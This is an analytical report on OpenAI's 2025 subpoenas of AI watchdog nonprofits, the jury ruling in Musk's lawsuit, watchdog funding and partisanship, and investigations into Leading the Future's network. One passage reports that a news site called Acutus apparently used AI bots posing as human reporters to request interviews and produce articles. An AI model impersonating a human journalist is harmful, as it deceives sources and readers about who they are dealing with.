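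This argument doesn't apply to the Midas Project, which had filed nothing in the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that Ekō and Legal Advocates hadn't filed briefs either. He also wrote that Encode had disclosed funding information in its brief, and that nonprofits routinely file amicus briefs without anyone subpoenaing them. Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief in the same case. Page wasn't neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter, but anyone with access to the court filings can check who filed what.

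The requests limited to Musk are the easiest to defend. Page accepted that because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment, it was entitled to relevant information from third parties, as long as its requests were narrow and it had grounds for them. Mowshowitz called the subpoenas "lawfare" but didn't fault the request about Musk's donations.

OpenAI had already asked Encode about indirect contributions in request 4, which weakens any argument that it needed full donor lists in case Musk had given money through an intermediary. The demand for all documents on OpenAI's structure is even harder to justify, because OpenAI has its own governance records and stood to gain mostly its critics' correspondence and plans. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. He may be right about how lawyers draft subpoenas, but a small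 nonprofit still has to pay for the negotiation.

### The replies

Johnston denied any link to Musk. He wrote to Kwon that the Midas Project had "never spoken with or taken funding from Musk", and that he would gladly have said so if OpenAI had asked. He had publicly called OpenAI "saintly" compared with how Musk runs xAI. He also told Field that the organisation's tax form showed less than $75,000 in income the previous year, so if Musk was paying, he was being "very thrifty about it". The figure rules out a large gift that year, but it doesn't identify the donors or cover 2025, when the Midas Project published the Files.

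Kwon's point about timing is stronger than Johnston's answer suggests. Johnston said in October 2025 that the Midas Project had formed 19 months earlier, which is March 2024, about five months before Musk's federal suit. But Musk had already sued in a California state court at the end of February 2024, a suit he withdrew that June, so the Midas Project formed within weeks of his first suit. That is still weak evidence that he funded it. Anyone worried about OpenAI's nonprofit could have been reacting to the same news as Musk, and Page pointed out that all the subpoenaed groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk.

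OpenAI found little public evidence for its suspicions, and one of its clues was a mistake. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI took the name as a possible connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

OpenAI probably would not have accepted a simple denial from Johnston. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that her organisation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise, but OpenAI still subpoenaed it. OpenAI was preparing for trial and had some reason to want more than an informal assurance, but it could have got a formal answer by asking each group only about Musk and his associates.

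### Objections from OpenAI's staff

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made the most prominent objection from inside the company. He wrote on X, in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public.

He compared the episode to the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. He thought the company had corrected that mistake quickly and should have learned from it that people will stop trusting OpenAI if it even seems to go after "the little guy". Kwon defended the subpoenas in two rounds of posts and did not apologise.

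Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but criticised "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work", Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had covered such cases for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving like this, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them poorly. If he was right, the lawyers may have gone further than the company's leaders intended. That could explain why the company demanded so much in August, but not why Kwon defended the demands in October, when he had the text in front of him.

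### What OpenAI obtained

OpenAI seems to have got very little. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had "not said anything since". Kwon's account is compatible with this. He wrote that the lawyers on both sides had been civil, that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that discovery had closed. He added that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered".

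The outcome is less clear for the Midas Project. Johnston's lawyer told him he didn't have to produce everything, and Field reports that he had "for now" avoided providing the full extent of what OpenAI wanted. He may have handed over some documents, such as a statement about Musk.

OpenAI asked a judge to make Meta comply, but there is no sign that it did so with Encode or the Midas Project. This counts somewhat against the theory that it wanted to overwhelm them with legal work, because a court fight would have cost them far more. But it also makes it harder to believe that OpenAI considered their documents important to its case. Johnston suspected that the aim was to keep critics busy in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided on the restructuring. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI intended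 this.

No evidence has emerged publicly that Musk funded or directed the Midas Project or Encode. On a page about Musk that was online in November 2026, OpenAI refers to a "smear campaign headed by Elon and his intermediaries" and to evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg, but it doesn't name any of the subpoenaed nonprofits. The nonprofits withheld documents, so their records can't settle the matter. But OpenAI could also demand evidence from Musk, a party to the lawsuit, and any payments to its critics would have left traces in his records. OpenAI had a strong reason to publicise such a payment, so its silence after a year of litigation is fairly good evidence that it didn't find one.

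### How Musk's case ended

In April 2026, before the trial, the judge in Musk's suit let him drop his fraud claims, which left two of the original 26, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk still alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May to reject both claims. They found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory, but that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Musk said he would appeal.

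The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The Decoder (2026) reports that they answered only questions about the deadline. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also didn't reach one of OpenAI's defences, that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its employees for a rival. The verdict also didn't settle whether he had coordinated with OpenAI's critics.

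OpenAI's page about Musk leaves this out. It says that a jury found against him "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". Readers could easily conclude that the jury had considered his accusations and found them false. Anyone who cites the verdict in a dossier should mention the deadline.

### Effects on the watchdogs

Johnston told Field that the subpoenas "kind of made" the Midas Project "uninsurable." When he looked for insurance against legal costs afterwards, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. He called this another way of constraining speech.

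This is Johnston's own account, and he names no insurers. Some might have refused anyway, since a one-person organisation that accuses very rich companies of misconduct is an unattractive customer. But his explanation is plausible, and being uninsured is a serious problem for a watchdog. A company that objects to an entry can sue for defamation, and an uninsured nonprofit with less than $75,000 a year could run out of money long before it won. That risk could discourage the Midas Project from publishing even if OpenAI didn't intend it.

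The subpoenas also put confidential sources at risk. The OpenAI Files cites public material, but according to Field, its compilers had also spoken in confidence with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, and held private information about signatories of the open letter. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees were talking to a critic.

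People who know this may be less willing to talk to a watchdog, even though Johnston didn't hand everything over. Journalists can often invoke legal protections for their sources, but it is less certain that an advocacy group could. Dossiers that rely on public documents are safer, because a subpoena can't expose the author of a blog post that anyone can read. But a subpoena could still reach the conversations that help a compiler find and understand those documents.

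The Midas Project continued to criticise OpenAI, publishing its accusations about GPT-5.3-Codex six months after the subpoenas and those about the missing risk tiers a year after them. The dispute also gave the Files new publicity. Page listed the site among the campaigns that the subpoenaed groups had worked on, and Mowshowitz encouraged his readers to share the links. Bell worried that people would discuss the subpoenas instead of the restructuring, which she considered far more important.

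### OpenAI's silence on the Files

In his posts about the subpoenas, Kwon questioned who was funding the Midas Project and when it had formed, but he didn't dispute any specific entry in the OpenAI Files. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge when the site launched, and it is not known to have publicly identified any entry as false.

That silence doesn't show that the entries are accurate. Kwon's questions don't help establish whether they are, because who a donor is doesn't affect whether a quotation is complete or a director recused himself.

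## Who funds the watchdogs and whether they are partisan

Donors can influence which companies a watchdog investigates, though an accurate quotation is accurate no matter who funded the work. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for its donor records. Some of that information was already public, because Johnston had described his finances when he asked for donations.

### What each project has disclosed

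In a funding application from late 2024, The Midas Project reported that it had run its first months on less than $25,000 and volunteer help. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds a lot of work on AI risk, and most of the rest came from individuals. Johnston had requested $150,000 in that funding round and was looking for the remaining $119,000.

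Some institutions reportedly found adversarial watchdog work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk. That probably narrows the donors to people who already worry a lot about AI.

Johnston later said the group's 2024 income was under $75,000, citing its tax form. Even a full tax return might not list the donors, because American public charities can leave their names out of the published copy.

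When The Midas Project launched in 2024, a commenter complained that its website named neither staff nor backers, and told Johnston that "you could be a competitor of the company you are targeting". Johnston replied that annual filings would make details of the funding public, but this was less reassuring than it sounded. He had a better argument for protecting individual contributors, which was that the work could "make some powerful enemies". OpenAI's subpoenas later showed that this concern was justified.

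The Midas Project says on its donation page that it doesn't accept "direct corporate contributions" from companies in the industries it monitors, or gifts from those companies' leaders. It also reserves the right to decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its actual or perceived independence. The policy is undated. It would let an ordinary engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI donate, and it doesn't mention money that arrives through a fund.

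The OpenAI Files states more narrowly that no competitor of OpenAI supported the project. Stein-Perlman described AI Lab Watch as unfunded and unaffiliated. The Tech Oversight Project started in 2022 with money from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated digital coins that the institute valued at about $665 million.

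### The investor behind the $31,000 grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes other people's money. In the first half of 2021 it had two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, according to its *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). Six recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do, and adjusted their estimates after discussing them. The fund then used the estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. A grant from such a round reflects several people's judgement, and the donor may have had little to do with choosing the recipient.

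Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the fund's main backer. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and, in 2021, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. He is the most likely source of the money that reached the Midas Project, but this can't be confirmed from the list of funders, which dates from three years earlier. If he has kept his shares, the Midas Project's largest known institutional grant probably came from a part-owner of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

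The Midas Project's policy doesn't prohibit the grant. The fund isn't an AI company, and a shareholder isn't part of a company's leadership unless he also has a post there. The clause on perceived independence would have allowed Johnston to refuse the grant but didn't require him to. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had wanted to know whether OpenAI's critics had backers with stakes in its competitors. The Midas Project probably does have such a backer, though indirectly.

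But the funder turned down four fifths of the request, which someone trying to pay for attacks on OpenAI would be unlikely to do. The Midas Project could easily deal with the problem by disclosing the grant and Tallinn's investment wherever it compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

### Whether they serve OpenAI's competitors

The grant is only one reason to suspect a bias towards Anthropic. The Midas Project's largest dossier is about OpenAI, which the group has twice accused of breaking the law, while the Seoul Tracker gave Anthropic the best grade. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk also tend to think better of Anthropic than of its rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, citing safety, and it has since hired others from the same circles, including Jan Leike. A compiler with friends at Anthropic may be more receptive to its explanations, even if no donor asks for that. Stein-Perlman,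 who took no money, still warned readers that he heard more about Anthropic than about Google DeepMind.

The Midas Project has criticised Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as OpenAI, so it isn't simply working for any of them. Anthropic's B- doesn't need a hidden motive to explain it either, since AI Lab Watch also ranked Anthropic first, and Wang and colleagues ranked it second to OpenAI.

These checks are better at ruling out a crude bias than a mild one. A watchdog can criticise every company and still accept one company's excuses more readily. Model Republic accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning for dropping its pledge to pause, and it is hard to know whether it would have been as sympathetic to OpenAI for the same decision. The heavy attention to OpenAI could also be explained without bias, because OpenAI was the company trying to change its legal form and had made unusually specific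 pledges about that form.

The evidence for a bias towards Musk is much weaker. His gift to the Future of Life Institute came eight years before he founded xAI, and the institute's reviewers graded xAI well below OpenAI in July 2026. No public evidence links him to the Midas Project's funding.

### Party politics

Of the watchdogs, the Tech Oversight Project is the easiest to portray as an arm of the Democratic Party. In 2026 it and 13 other organisations urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future, as it recounts in *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections but must name its donors. Technology investors and executives fund it to help candidates who oppose strict AI regulation.

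The Tech Oversight Project also uses partisan language. In *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* (June 2026), it announced a poll in two congressional districts, one represented by a Democrat and one by a Republican. It reported that more than half of the voters in the Democrat's district considered it a red flag if a candidate endorsed policies backed by "Big Tech billionaires in bed with Donald Trump". If the pollsters used anything like that wording, the result mainly measures what those voters think of Trump.

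But the two politicians jointly wrote a draft law to override state AI rules, and the poll was meant to pressure both. A group that mainly wanted Democrats to win would also have little reason to tell them to refuse money from a rich super PAC, unless it thought taking the money would lose them votes. The Tech Oversight Project does argue that, so its advice could serve the party as well as its own cause. Opposition to large technology companies still explains its choices better than party loyalty does.

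The charge of partisanship fits the Midas Project poorly. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) drew attention to suspiciously similar posts in which more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill, sponsored by Republican Brian Mast, would keep advanced AI chips from going to China. The similarities hint at coordination but don't show that anyone was paid, which Johnston raises as a question in his headline. The people he has investigated since include Republican consultants and Josh Vlasto, a veteran Democratic operative who helps run Leading the Future. As a charity, the Midas Project cannot legally support or oppose candidates.

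### Campaigning for regulation

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broadest accusation, blaming public hostility to AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The sum isn't absurd for the whole movement, since Buterin's gift alone was worth two thirds of it on paper, but the Midas Project's income for 2024 was less than $100,000. Money spent on persuading people also doesn't show that they would otherwise have liked AI.

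A more modest version of the charge is true, since several of these watchdogs favor stricter AI regulation. In its launch post, The Midas Project called regulation the most promising answer to AI risk and described public pressure as a way to make companies act in the meantime. Johnston mentioned in the same post that he was a board member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Tech Oversight Project also campaign openly for stricter rules.

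Johnston took his method from the animal welfare movement, where he had worked for The Humane League. Activists there expose a food company that keeps hens in battery cages, its customers object, and the company promises to change. Once enough companies have promised, the others look bad. He wrote that similar campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had probably gone further than was good for society, but he didn't expect the same mistake with AI, because he considers it uniquely dangerous.

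The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes the coding agent Devin and had published no safety policy. A commenter asked why Johnston hadn't picked one of the companies that train the largest models. Johnston largely agreed that those companies mattered more, but he wanted a campaign he could win, and he said Cognition was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Cognition later published an acceptable use policy, which he didn't consider strong enough.

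That is a sensible way to choose a campaign target, but it works poorly for deciding which companies belong in a dossier. The Seoul Tracker mostly avoids this problem because it grades every signatory on a fixed list. Watchtower is more exposed to it, since its compilers decide which policy changes and apparent violations deserve an article. Readers therefore can't use the number of entries about a company to measure how badly it behaves.

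### The investigations of Leading the Future's network

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was probably software. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any editor or reporter. An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written. The site's public code contained a button for generating story drafts and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site had also published 42 articles that its own automated review had marked as needing revision.

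Johnston's subtler task was to find out who was paying. His headline stated that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding it", which depends on a chain of connections:

| Connection | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes the articles | Detector results, the site's code, reviews completed in a median of 44 seconds | Very well |
| The public relations firm Novus runs the site | Its president wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to it, and some articles favoured Novus clients | Plausible |
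| Novus works for Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy | Novus's published client list | Well |
| Targeted Victory is close to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Well |
| Leading the Future pays for articles on the site | Shared arguments and targets | Weakly, when Johnston published |
| OpenAI pays | Donations by its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Not shown |

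Johnston marked his inference with "If I'm right". Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

Leading the Future then supplied some of the missing evidence in a reply reproduced by Obsolete. "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," the super PAC wrote. It added that an outside vendor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had ended its relationship with the vendor. The reply doesn't establish that Leading the Future financed the site or ordered any article, and it contradicts the suggestion that the super PAC's leaders knew about the site.

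In *ICYMI* (4 May 2026), the Tech Oversight Project treated the super PAC's involvement as proved, writing that the Midas Project had "exposed that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site". Johnston had written that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, and had warned that this inference might be wrong. His article is the better source to cite for the investigation because it includes these reservations.

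In June, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. One account, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI, while the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them. According to Obsolete, "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman.

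Within days, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the anonymous accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission confirms the central finding. It doesn't show who approved the rifle post, or that the super PAC was "funding false-flag calls for violence", as a Tech Oversight Project headline claimed. The post was menacing and dishonest, but to support that claim, the group would need evidence of what the vendor was hired to write.

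### How far the trail leads to OpenAI

Johnston's phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" is also disputable. Brockman and his wife had given the super PAC, Leading the Future (LTF), $25 million by June, half as much as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up LTF, but the company wrote on 1 June that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

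Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent a corporate donor, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. Leading the Future's disclosures can show the super PAC's donors, but Build American AI would have to publish its own donors to settle the question. Until it does, "a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped finance" is more accurate than "OpenAI's super PAC." Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI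 and Leading the Future may be telling the truth when they distance themselves from Acutus, because networks like this one keep their members far enough apart to deny responsibility.

Some groups that want more regulation also hide their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing where it came from. Transformer published this criticism even though it supports much of the group's agenda. The Midas Project would be more convincing as a monitor of hidden political money if it also criticized undisclosed funding among groups it agrees with.

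### What the political work does to the record-keeping

The investigations give readers some reason to trust Johnston's research. He twice reported a connection to Leading the Future's network on incomplete evidence, and each time the other side admitted that a vendor was involved. But tracing websites is a different skill from working out what a safety framework requires, and most of his errors with OpenAI's documents were misinterpretations.

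Johnston was also a party to the dispute. He disclosed in the Acutus article that an anonymous account had been attacking him with AI-generated posts, and he attributed the account to the same political network. A newspaper would probably have given the story to someone else, but The Midas Project was too small to do that easily. The disclosure at least lets readers take his position into account. One reader liked the article but thought it should state who funds Model Republic.

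Johnston also argued in the article that a super PAC's use of Acutus would contradict OpenAI's ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, a claim that belongs in a dossier. That ban applies to OpenAI's customers, and he suggested only that the site was "perhaps" running on OpenAI's models. A dossier entry would need to identify the model and show that OpenAI knew about the use or had paid for it. Without that evidence, it could record at most that a customer may have broken OpenAI's rules.

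However, the publicity led OpenAI to make a new public statement. In its 1 June post, it wrote that groups advocating on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning fake grassroots campaigns, and that no outside political group represents its views. Later compilers can compare these statements with what OpenAI and its executives do.

The work also takes time. While Johnston was examining Acutus's code in the spring of 2026, the home page of the OpenAI Files still described the restructuring as a plan. The investigation may not be why the page was out of date, but a group this small can't investigate a super PAC and keep several trackers current without a lot more money. New investigations also attract more readers and donors than corrections to old entries do.

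In his 2024 application, Johnston also warned that his work might polarise people at AI companies and turn them against safety concerns. At OpenAI, the dispute over Leading the Future seems to have turned some employees against their own management. Staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, Transformer reported. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that several employees had donated more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC by July. Brockman, who had promised $50 million with his wife, told colleagues in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more than the $25 million already donated. The Midas Project was one source of that pressure, along with Lorenz's reporting and the super PAC's own campaigns.
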